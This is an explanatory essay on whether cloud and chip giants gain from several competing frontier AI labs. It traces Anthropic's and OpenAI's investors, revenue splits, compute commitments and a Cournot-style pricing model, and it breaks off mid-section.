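# Why large platform firms might prefer several competing frontier AI labs, and what that does to safety

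## Who sells what: chips, clouds, models and applications

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Most labs rent this compute from much larger companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centres, and Nvidia designs many of the chips inside them. These four are platform firms, companies that sell computing, chips or software distribution that others build on.

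Platform firms supply the labs, have bought shares in them, and host and resell their models to business customers. They do this even though they also train models that compete with the ones they resell. Microsoft remains OpenAI's most important backer, and Amazon and Google have both made major commitments to Anthropic, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

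That raises the questions of whether platform firms gain more from several competing labs than from one dominant lab or one they own outright, and whether the public is safer with several. The answers can differ, because an arrangement can make Amazon money while leaving the public worse off, or the reverse.

### One payment, four layers

Suppose an insurance company wants software that reads claim letters and drafts replies. The software its staff see is the application. The application relies on a model to do the reading and writing. The model runs in a cloud, a network of data centres whose owner rents out computing, and the cloud runs on chips.

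The insurer could buy a finished application from a software company. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a firm that adapts a model for end users a deployer, and gives as an example Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. This insurer decides to be its own deployer and picks Claude. It doesn't need an account with Anthropic, because Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude to corporate customers through a service called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). The insurer already rents storage from AWS, so the charge for Claude is added to its existing bill.

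The size of that line depends on use. Labs charge by the token, a short chunk of text. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from business customers on usage-based fees, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

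If the insurer owes $100 this month, Amazon collects the money and keeps a distribution fee. Reuters obtained a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and calculated that Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025, or roughly $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion. The figures appear in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that rate, about $84 of the insurer's $100 reaches Anthropic.

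Anthropic nonetheless records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a selling expense, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI records some of its cloud sales net of the platform's share. The two labs' revenue figures are therefore not directly comparable, and OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's sales by billions of dollars.

Anthropic then has to pay for computing. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research into future models, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If those costs are spread evenly over revenue, about $15 of the insurer's $100 goes to answering requests and about $60 to building the next models. Much of this money goes back to the cloud companies because, as Kahn explained, they own the data centres and chips that Claude runs on.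 Amazon can thus earn from the same $100 twice, once by selling Claude and once by renting computing to Anthropic. This split is a rough estimate, because the costs are company-wide averages and the 16-cent fee comes from the year before.

The cloud provider also has to pay for chips. If Claude ran on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) to answer the insurer, part of Amazon's income went to Nvidia when Amazon bought them. If it ran on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs, Amazon kept more of the money.

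Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The other customers buy directly from Anthropic, so no marketplace takes a cut. Cloud companies still earn something from those sales because the requests run largely on rented machines.

### Which firm sits where

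Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a presence in every layer. Nvidia's business is mostly in one.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Its own models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | AWS, including Bedrock | Nova | Alexa, its online shop |
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, office software |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | MAI, plus rights to OpenAI's models | Windows, Office, Copilot |
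| Nvidia | GPUs and the software that runs them | Little; it mainly supplies cloud companies | Nemotron | Little |

The table doesn't show an important difference between Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Microsoft may use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so it can build OpenAI's models into its own products as well as resell them, and the two companies share revenue on important products. Amazon has no comparable rights over Claude. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes Amazon as closer to a distributor with a data centre attached. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Bedrock, Amazon could no longer sell it.

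Nvidia's strength comes from how hard it is for customers to switch to other chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) attributes the company's position to its software as well as its chips. Engineers tune a model to the chips it trains on, so moving it to another design takes significant effort and may reduce performance. Anthropic spreads its work over Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. This gives it some protection from any single supplier, but Amazon and Google are also cloud providers that sell competing models.

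Some frontier labs are parts of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta trains its models in-house. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that SpaceX owns xAI, the maker of Grok. In China, Alibaba develops the Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud.

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent in the narrower sense that platform firms hold shares in them but do not own them. Anthropic's arrangements are easier to inspect. Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% once the planned share sale is complete, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These are minority stakes, too small to control the company, and the shares generally carry no votes. Under Anthropic's prospectus, formally its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders would have 50.1%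 of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

A supplier can influence a lab in ways other than voting. Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing. It added that its cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate computing or promote its models, according to 龙.

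Companies are also expanding across layers. SpaceX owns one lab, and another, Anthropic, has committed to buy computing from it. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic both entered the top ten cloud infrastructure businesses in the third quarter of 2026, by the count of the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Synergy had already listed OpenAI among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers at the end of 2025.

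### Many labs, interchangeable models, independent owners

A fragmented market here means one in which several labs offer models close enough in quality that customers can switch among them. A market can have such interchangeable models, a large number of labs, or a spread of independent owners without having the other two, though people often conflate these conditions.

The number of labs is a poor measure of how fragmented the market is. Even with ten labs, customers with hard problems have no good alternative if one lab's model is far better than the rest.

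Equal quality also doesn't guarantee that customers can switch. After a year with Claude, the insurer's staff have learned how the model misreads handwritten dates, and they have built tests and instructions around its behavior. A rival might score just as well on public benchmarks, but the insurer would have to redo much of that work. Xu and colleagues treat this as the central friction in the business, because experience with one family of models makes that family cheaper to keep using. Customers are less locked in when their experience carries over to a competitor's model. How interchangeable models are therefore depends on the customer, and a student who wants help with an essay can switch far more easily than a bank can.

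Gemini and Claude may be close substitutes for the insurer, and different people run the labs that make them. But Google owns Gemini outright and has a share in the profits from Claude, so it still has a financial interest in a customer who switches from Gemini to Claude.

The layers underneath can be concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2* (Haranas, 2026). TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts Amazon's share at 28%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 14% in the last quarter of 2025. Many smaller sellers share the rest. These figures include ordinary work such as storage and web hosting, so they measure AI computing only loosely. The three leaders do compete with each other, and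 in the year to the third quarter of 2026 Google's share rose three percentage points while Amazon's fell three.

GPT and Claude are both sold through all three big clouds, so the insurer can switch from one to the other and still pay Amazon. Both models may also run on chips from the same designer. Marciniak writes, "Apparent product variety can therefore coexist with concentrated infrastructural power." The labs do compete in such a market, and the insurer may get a better price as a result, but that competition does not extend to the cloud companies.

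### What it means for a company to "prefer" several labs

A company has no single mind, so the claim that Amazon or Microsoft prefers several labs can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence.

A preference for several labs can mean a stated aim, which executives may write in a board paper, an email or a letter to shareholders. Internal documents from before any dispute are the best evidence of this, because the people writing them had little reason to misrepresent their aims. Public statements are weaker evidence. Any company that sells several models would say "We offer customers a choice of models", and a company under investigation has every reason to repeat it.

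A preference for several labs can also mean a pattern of conduct, in which the firm funds competing labs, supplies them and sells their models beside its own. Contracts, company filings and product catalogues can establish this conduct, but motive is harder to establish. Amazon may stock several labs' models because it wants none of them to dominate, or because customers asked for them. The best evidence of motive is a sacrifice by the firm, such as paying to keep a second lab going when the first already meets demand, or turning down exclusive rights it could have had.

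Contracts also reflect what both sides wanted. OpenAI has won more freedom over time to use clouds other than Microsoft's, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. OpenAI had its own reasons to want that freedom, and Microsoft may have granted it reluctantly, so the presence of GPT models on several clouds does not necessarily show that the platforms prefer openness.

Finally, "prefer" can describe what a profit-seeking firm would choose in an economic model, whatever its executives think or say. In Xu and colleagues' model, for example, a developer licenses an AI model to a deployer, and a rival developer arrives later. If the first developer and the deployer merge, the merged firm saves the licence fee and invests more in adapting the AI model, but gives up the chance to switch to a rival model that is cheaper to adapt. The merger raises the two firms' joint profit when the deployer learns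 a lot from experience, but can lower it when the deployer learns little.

Extending this to Amazon would suggest that a company selling AI to others may do better by keeping its choice of labs open than by tying itself to one, but the model has no cloud company, and nobody in it earns money from renting out chips. A result of this sort shows that a preference would be rational under certain assumptions. To show that a real firm has that preference, one must check that its business fits the assumptions, here about how much customers learn and how much of that learning they can take elsewhere, and that the firm behaves as the model predicts.

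## The investment record: who funds which labs, and on what terms

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, although the two labs compete for many of the same customers. Google owns part of Anthropic. A firm might fund two rivals because it expects both to rise in value, wants both to buy its computing, or wants more than one lab to survive. The terms of the deals help distinguish these motives.

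### Who holds what

The figures for Anthropic are the most reliable because its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes from the final prospectus. These figures are slightly smaller than the 14.7% and 13.7% EconoTimes had reported from a preliminary filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic must spend with each cloud company.

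The OpenAI figures come from press reports and estimates. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, described Amazon's investment, citing the Financial Times. An economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), gives Microsoft's early payments. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated several of the percentages in March and warned that the numbers weren't perfect. A dash in the table means these accounts don't give the term.

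| Investor | Lab | Money paid or promised | Share of the lab | Votes | Linked computing | Date of the share figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $18bn paid, of up to $33bn promised | 14.6% | None | At least $110bn, to April 2036 | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | About $33bn paid | 13.4% | None | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5bn, plus shares bought at the flotation | 1.3% (Siegler's estimate) | – | At least $44.9bn, to June 2033 | March 2026 |
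| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10bn, plus shares bought at the flotation | 2.6% (Siegler's estimate) | – | Up to about 1 gigawatt running on Nvidia chips | March 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | More than $13bn from 2019 to 2023 | About 23% (Siegler's estimate) | No control | – | March 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50bn paid | About 5% | No control | Chip and cloud agreements | August 2026 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30bn in the 2026 funding round | About 4% (Siegler's estimate) | No control | – | March 2026 |
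| Nvidia | xAI | Part of a $20bn funding round | – | – | xAI's data centre runs on Nvidia chips | January 2026 |

Microsoft initially gave OpenAI money and computing in return for a claim on roughly 49% of its future profits, instead of ordinary shares. After OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, Microsoft owned 27% of it. Siegler puts the stake at 23%, after accounting for the new shares OpenAI sold to others in 2026.

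Nvidia once planned a much larger stake in OpenAI. The two companies signed a letter of intent for $100 billion, but the plan stalled in February 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Some press tallies of AI deals exceed $800 billion, but they mix signed contracts with letters of intent, so they are a poor guide to how much money any firm has put at risk.

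*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that Nvidia also backed xAI in January 2026. SpaceX now owns xAI, so a current percentage stake for Nvidia would mean little. Labs can also raise money elsewhere. In March 2026, the French bank BNP Paribas supported an $830 million debt financing for a data centre at Mistral, a Paris lab, and that September it bought shares in Mistral's funding round. These sums are small beside those in the table.

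The percentages for Anthropic will change as it issues more shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before trading began, describes an option for the banks selling the shares to buy up to 124 million more. Those shares equal about 1% of the total, and issuing them would reduce Amazon's stake by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares generally gain voting rights when sold to an unrelated buyer.

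Amazon's 14.6% stake also leaves out the large part of its investment that it made through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic, and the extra shares would be worth about $128 billion at the flotation price of $83 each. A contract stops the notes from converting once Amazon reaches 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive this cap. Amazon already appears to be above 12%, so the cap is presumably based on a different count of Anthropic's shares. For instance, Amazon's $161 billion of shares are only about 11% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, which suggests that the valuation includes many shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

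### From investment to revenue to paper profit

In April 2026, Amazon paid Anthropic $5 billion for a new class of non-voting shares. Amazon said it might add up to $20 billion over time (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). By October, up to $15 billion was still to come. Anthropic can draw this money in blocks of $5 billion, each when it meets a target for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026).

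In the same month, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. If it spends less, it must pay the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Amazon books revenue from the promise only as it delivers the capacity, which it first has to build and connect to power. Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's sales, which were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). The contract matters more for AWS's future sales. Sean calculates that it makes up about 19% of the backlog, the orders that customers have signed for and AWS has yet to deliver.

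Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock and keeps a fee, as with the insurer's $100. So far, the investment has given Amazon a large cloud customer and a product to resell.

The last step is revaluation, in which Amazon reports a higher value for its holding as Anthropic's value rises. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. Amazon valued its preferred shares at $56.40 each, close to the price in Anthropic's latest funding round, and its notes at the equivalent of $79.44 a share, based on its own estimate of what they would sell for. Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $15.7 billion less. The flotation price was later higher than either company's estimate.

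These revaluations can outweigh changes in a platform firm's ordinary results. Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the 2025 quarter had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free Anthropic notes that the ownership cap has kept from converting. When they fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial contracts, which Zinner calls a set-off. Outsiders would then find it harder to separate Amazon's investment from its payments for services.

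### The bills Anthropic must pay

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, up from $269.4 billion in the October filing. The increase came from Google's contract, which grew from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. An earlier report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner cautions that the two figures for Google may not cover the same agreements.

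The three contracts make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for in computing and infrastructure, and they are among the hardest to leave. Anthropic can drop parts of Microsoft's contract only where Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity or breaches the agreement. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but from early 2027 either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. The $895.4 billion total therefore overstates what Anthropic must pay if its business slows.

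The total also leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, some of it from Google. Anthropic has kept this estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices, delivery and deployment.

Google's investment in Anthropic has conditions too. Fortune reported in June that Google had committed up to $40 billion in April, with $30 billion of it contingent on milestones. The October prospectus listed up to $20 billion in further financing, available through 2030. Google can delay some of it if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and the total falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the flotation. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, so around $10 billion of the financing should remain.

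### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds

Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The 48% given earlier covered only the first six months. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so the marketplaces' share in the third quarter alone must have been about 40%. Marketplace sales still grew fast, from an average of roughly $3.9 billion a quarter in the first half to $6.8 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic's direct sales grew faster.

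Cloud providers may also be keeping a larger share of each sale than in 2025. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. On $7.8 billion of marketplace sales, that would be a cut of at least a third, roughly double the 16% that Reuters calculated for 2025. Anthropic might then receive about $65 of the insurer's $100, instead of $84. But the fees could include payments for something other than marketplace sales, so the old rate may still apply to a simple purchase through Bedrock.

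Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It warned that a cloud company might favour another lab it has invested in, as Amazon has in OpenAI, or use what it learns about Anthropic's operations to improve its own models. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't establish that Amazon or Google has done either.

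Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that large parts of the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus are blacked out, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's investment and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's. Without the prices, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic pays more for computing than it would have paid a supplier that owned none of its shares. If it does, part of the investment is in effect a discount on the computing.

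The other companies' filings provide little of the missing information. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties, only four of which were named by both sides. Google's parent, Alphabet, referred to Anthropic as "a private company." Anthropic's own sections on major shareholders and related parties omit Amazon and Google because the rules define those groups by voting power.

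### How circular is the money?

People call financing circular when a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that such a loop inflated the value of AI labs. In Grogan's account, a cloud company buys shares in a lab at a valuation it declares, and the lab spends the money on that company's computing, which the company books as revenue. The lab's high costs make it look hard to compete with, which justifies a higher valuation, and that valuation becomes the starting point for the next investors. Because the cloud company also sells the computing, it has little reason to press the lab to spend less on it, as an ordinary shareholder would.

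The point about incentives is sound, but the point about valuations fits Amazon's April deal badly, because Amazon was hardly pushing the price up. It invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, below the $380 billion that other investors had accepted in February, and Anthropic had since received offers at more than $800 billion. Grogan also expected the labs' valuations to collapse, but Anthropic's roughly quadrupled between February and November.

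Amazon's and Microsoft's investments cover only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Amazon's $25 billion in the April deal is less than a quarter of the $110 billion minimum, and Microsoft's $5 billion is about a ninth of Anthropic's contract with Microsoft. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have paid for much of it. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue, and in the third quarter of 2026 they were about 58%. Revenue now exceeds these costs, although Anthropic has other expenses and some of its customers are the cloud companies that invest in it.

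The chip supplier Broadcom is a purer case of circular financing, because it lends Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom. It leases chip equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Anthropic can't draw any of this money in cash. In normal conditions the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt.

Even when most of the money comes from real customers, these arrangements expose a platform firm to several losses at once. If demand for Claude fell, Amazon could lose fees, the value of its Anthropic shares and perhaps some of the promised payments. *Memory Scarcity* makes the wider point that such financing shrinks when demand is lower than expected, which is when the labs need it most.

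Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. It owed $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Before the flotation, it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It needs growth to meet its longer commitments, and as Kahn pointed out, many of the customers paying for that growth can leave at any time.

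### Amazon's early payment to OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon put $15 billion into OpenAI and promised another $35 billion if OpenAI held a public share sale or made a major breakthrough in AI. By the end of July, OpenAI had done neither, but Amazon paid the whole amount anyway.

By paying early, Amazon gave up a protection it had negotiated. The gain on its OpenAI shares doesn't obviously explain why. According to the reports, OpenAI is worth about $852 billion and Amazon owns about 5% of it, which would make its stake worth about $43 billion. Both figures are rounded, but they don't suggest a profit like the one Amazon has made on Anthropic.

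In April, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud agreement, ending Microsoft's near-exclusive hold and letting AWS supply OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to the full investment only after that. Amazon seems to have cared more about being able to do business with OpenAI than about the milestones.

By October, Amazon had signed a new AWS agreement with OpenAI and was selling several GPT-6 models through Bedrock, alongside Claude. It had also launched a preview of an OpenAI-powered service that helps companies build AI agents.

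### Microsoft and Nvidia invest in Anthropic

Microsoft had made a similar move in November 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy up to one gigawatt of capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud and a similar amount using Nvidia's latest chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

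Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models, and its deal with Anthropic gave it a second lab's models to sell. The deal also made Claude the only frontier model on all three big clouds. In a video announcing it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other." He described an exchange of business and said nothing about wanting competition among labs.

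Microsoft didn't get exclusive rights. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic said that Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner. The terms don't show whether Microsoft wanted exclusivity and couldn't get it, or never asked.

Microsoft and Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale at the flotation. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares. The other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which make chips or memory. Every buyer Lichtenberg names sells computing or components for it.

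### Profit, custom or a wish for several labs

Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the flotation price. Any investor would be pleased with that return, so the gain alone is weak evidence of why they invested.

In April, Amazon paid $5 billion for Anthropic shares that would have been worth about $11 billion if Anthropic could have sold them at a valuation of $800 billion. Anthropic may have agreed the price before the higher offers came in. It may also have accepted less money because Amazon could supply computing, which most investors can't. Amazon releases its money in step with the computing capacity that Anthropic takes, which an investor interested only in returns would have no reason to do. Google's revenue targets are closer to what an ordinary investor might ask for.

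The deals could also be a way of securing customers, though Amazon doesn't need them to fill its data centres. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) that AWS will not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either. AWS could therefore have found other customers for the machines that Anthropic rents.

But Anthropic is an unusually useful customer for Amazon. It has committed for ten years, while the current shortage may last only two or three. Its use of Trainium also shows other buyers that the chip works, which helps Amazon compete with Nvidia. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's aims with both labs include promoting Trainium and making sure that AWS customers can use their models.

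That second aim comes close to wanting several labs. Jassy went further in October, predicting that within two to three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of work, and that most customers would use more than one. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, quotes Jassy as saying, "There is not one tool to rule the world." This is a seller's public forecast, so it is weak evidence of what Amazon would pay for.

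Amazon can also offer a variety of models without owning shares in the labs that make them. Bedrock sells Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai and Grok from SpaceX, and none of these labs appears among Amazon's investments in the table. Wanting to offer several models therefore can't fully explain Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI. It might explain part of the investment, if OpenAI would not have come to AWS without the money.

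Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also hurt its much larger stake in Anthropic, because it funded Anthropic's closest rival. If a stronger OpenAI lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its existing Anthropic shares, not counting any loss on its notes. An investor seeking to diversify would still have invested, as would a cloud company that wanted both labs as customers.

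If a platform firm invested in a lab that bought nothing from it, that would be a clear sign that the firm wanted several labs and not just several customers. Each investment by Amazon, Google or Microsoft in the table went to a lab that also did business with the investor's cloud. Nvidia has backed three competing labs, the most of the four firms, but all three run models on its chips.

Microsoft's conduct suggests that a platform firm can want to work with several labs without wanting its rivals to do the same. Microsoft invested in Anthropic, Amazon's main partner, and a few months later considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

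## Cheaper models, more cloud sales: the economics of complements

An insurer that uses Claude pays for a model and for the computing that runs it, and neither is any use without the other. Economists call such products complements. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of both. A cloud company therefore has a reason to want cheap models whether or not it sells any, and competition among labs is one way to get them. The argument is almost two centuries old, and it depends on conditions that the AI business only partly meets.

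### Copper, zinc and brass

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the theory in 1838, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. Suppose copper and zinc have no use except in brass, one firm owns all the copper, another owns all the zinc, and neither has any costs. Cournot showed that brass then costs more than it would if a single firm owned both metals, and that the two owners together earn less than that single firm would.

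When the copper owner adds a dollar to its price, it keeps that dollar on every kilogram it still sells. But some customers stop buying brass, and the zinc owner loses those sales too. Kadner-Graziano explains in ProMarket that each supplier ignores the harm it does to the other. As a result, both charge more than is good even for themselves.

The engineer Charles Ellet reached the same conclusion in 1839 about canals and railways, calculating that splitting a route between two companies would raise the toll by a third. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces this history and gives the general result:

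(P − C) / P = n / ε

P is the combined price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and n is the number of separate monopolists whose products the buyer needs. The last term, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. If the two metals have separate owners instead of a single one, n rises from 1 to 2 and the combined markup is higher.

### One cloud and one lab

Now suppose a cloud company and a lab take the place of the copper and zinc owners. Buyers would take 100 units of AI work if it were free, and one unit fewer for each dollar of the combined price. The cloud company charges c dollars per unit and the lab charges m, so buyers take 100 − c − m units. Again, neither company has any costs.

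The cloud earns c × (100 − c − m). For any given m, this is zero when c is zero and again when c reaches 100 − m, because nobody buys at that price. It peaks halfway between, at c = (100 − m)/2. By the same reasoning, the lab's best price is m = (100 − c)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm charges 33.3. Buyers then pay 66.7 in total and take 33.3 units, so the cloud and the lab each earn 33.3 × 33.3, or about 1,111.

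Suppose instead that several labs sell equally good models. A lab that charged more than its costs would lose its customers to one that charged slightly less, so m falls to zero. The cloud's best price is now (100 − 0)/2, or 50. Buyers take 50 units, so the cloud earns 2,500, more than twice as much as before, while the labs earn nothing. Buyers also gain, because they pay 50 instead of 66.7.

In the last case, there is again one lab, but the cloud owns 20% of it and has no say in its prices, much as Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic. The lab still charges m = (100 − c)/2. The cloud now receives c + 0.2m on each unit, so it earns (c + 0.2m) × (100 − c − m). Its earnings are zero at c = −0.2m and c = 100 − m, and highest halfway between them, at c = 50 − 0.6m. Solving the two equations gives c = 28.6 and m = 35.7, and buyers take 35.7 units. The cloud earns about 1,020 from computing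 and 255 from its fifth of the lab's profit, for a total of about 1,276 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

| Case | Cloud's price | Lab's price | Units sold | Cloud earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud, one lab | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| One cloud, competing labs | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| One cloud with 20% of one lab | 28.6 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 1,276, before paying for the stake |
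| Competing clouds, one lab | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

### Why shares are a poor substitute for competition

A cloud provider's stake in a lab adds little because the lab takes much of the benefit. Owning shares gives the provider a reason to cut its own price, since it receives some of the lab's extra profit, but the lab responds by charging more.

The cloud also has to buy the shares. If it paid their full value of 255, it would be left with 1,020, less than it earned with no stake. The purchase leaves it better off only if the price is below about 164. Amazon's large gain on Anthropic came from the growth of the whole business, which this single-period example leaves out.

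With a stake s in the lab, the cloud earns 10,000 / (3 − s)². A stake of 14.6%, like Amazon's in Anthropic, gives 1,228. When there are no costs, a resale fee has the same effect as a stake, because it also gives the cloud a share of the lab's price. Adding a 16% fee would give Amazon about 28 cents of each dollar spent on the model and raise the cloud's earnings to 1,354, still not much more than half of what it earns when labs compete.

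If the cloud bought the whole lab, the combined business would bring in 2,500, because a single owner would set the combined price at 50. *The Incentive for Vertical Integration* takes from Cournot the lesson that makers of complementary products have a reason to merge. But the lab's owners would want at least the 1,111 they could earn alone, leaving the cloud at most 1,389, so the cloud here prefers competing labs that somebody else pays for.

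The order in which the firms set prices also matters. If the cloud firm commits to a price first, as it might in a long contract, it charges 50, the lab responds with 25, and the cloud firm earns 1,250. Competition among labs would still double its earnings.

### "Commoditize your complements"

Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, turned the idea into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). He wrote that smart companies commoditise whatever their customers buy alongside their own product. A commoditised product is interchangeable among sellers, so competition drives its price towards cost. Gwern (*Laws of Tech*) thinks Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

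Spolsky's best example is the personal computer. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM, it deliberately kept the licence non-exclusive. Other manufacturers copied IBM's machine and licensed the same system from Microsoft. Competition cut the price of computers, so more people bought them. Each computer needed an operating system, so Microsoft sold more licences without having to own a computer maker or pick the best one.

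A cloud company can do something similar by offering many labs' models through one service, as Amazon does with Bedrock, so that changing models takes little work. But Spolsky also explained why the strategy might fail for a company in Amazon's position. Software firms can easily make hardware interchangeable by writing a small layer of code that lets a program run on any machine. Hardware firms find it very hard to do the same to software, because small differences between programs, such as the keyboard shortcut that kept Spolsky from changing web browsers, make people reluctant to switch.

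In Spolsky's argument, clouds and chips correspond to the hardware. Anthropic already runs Claude on three chip designs, while the insurer has a year's worth of tests and instructions written for Claude. By his reasoning, it may be easier for the labs to make clouds interchangeable than for the clouds to make models interchangeable.

### Nadella on cheap models and dominant ones

Microsoft's Satya Nadella has come closest to stating this strategy in public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, interviewed him in November 2025 (*Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*). They asked why the labs wouldn't end up with all the profit as their models improved.

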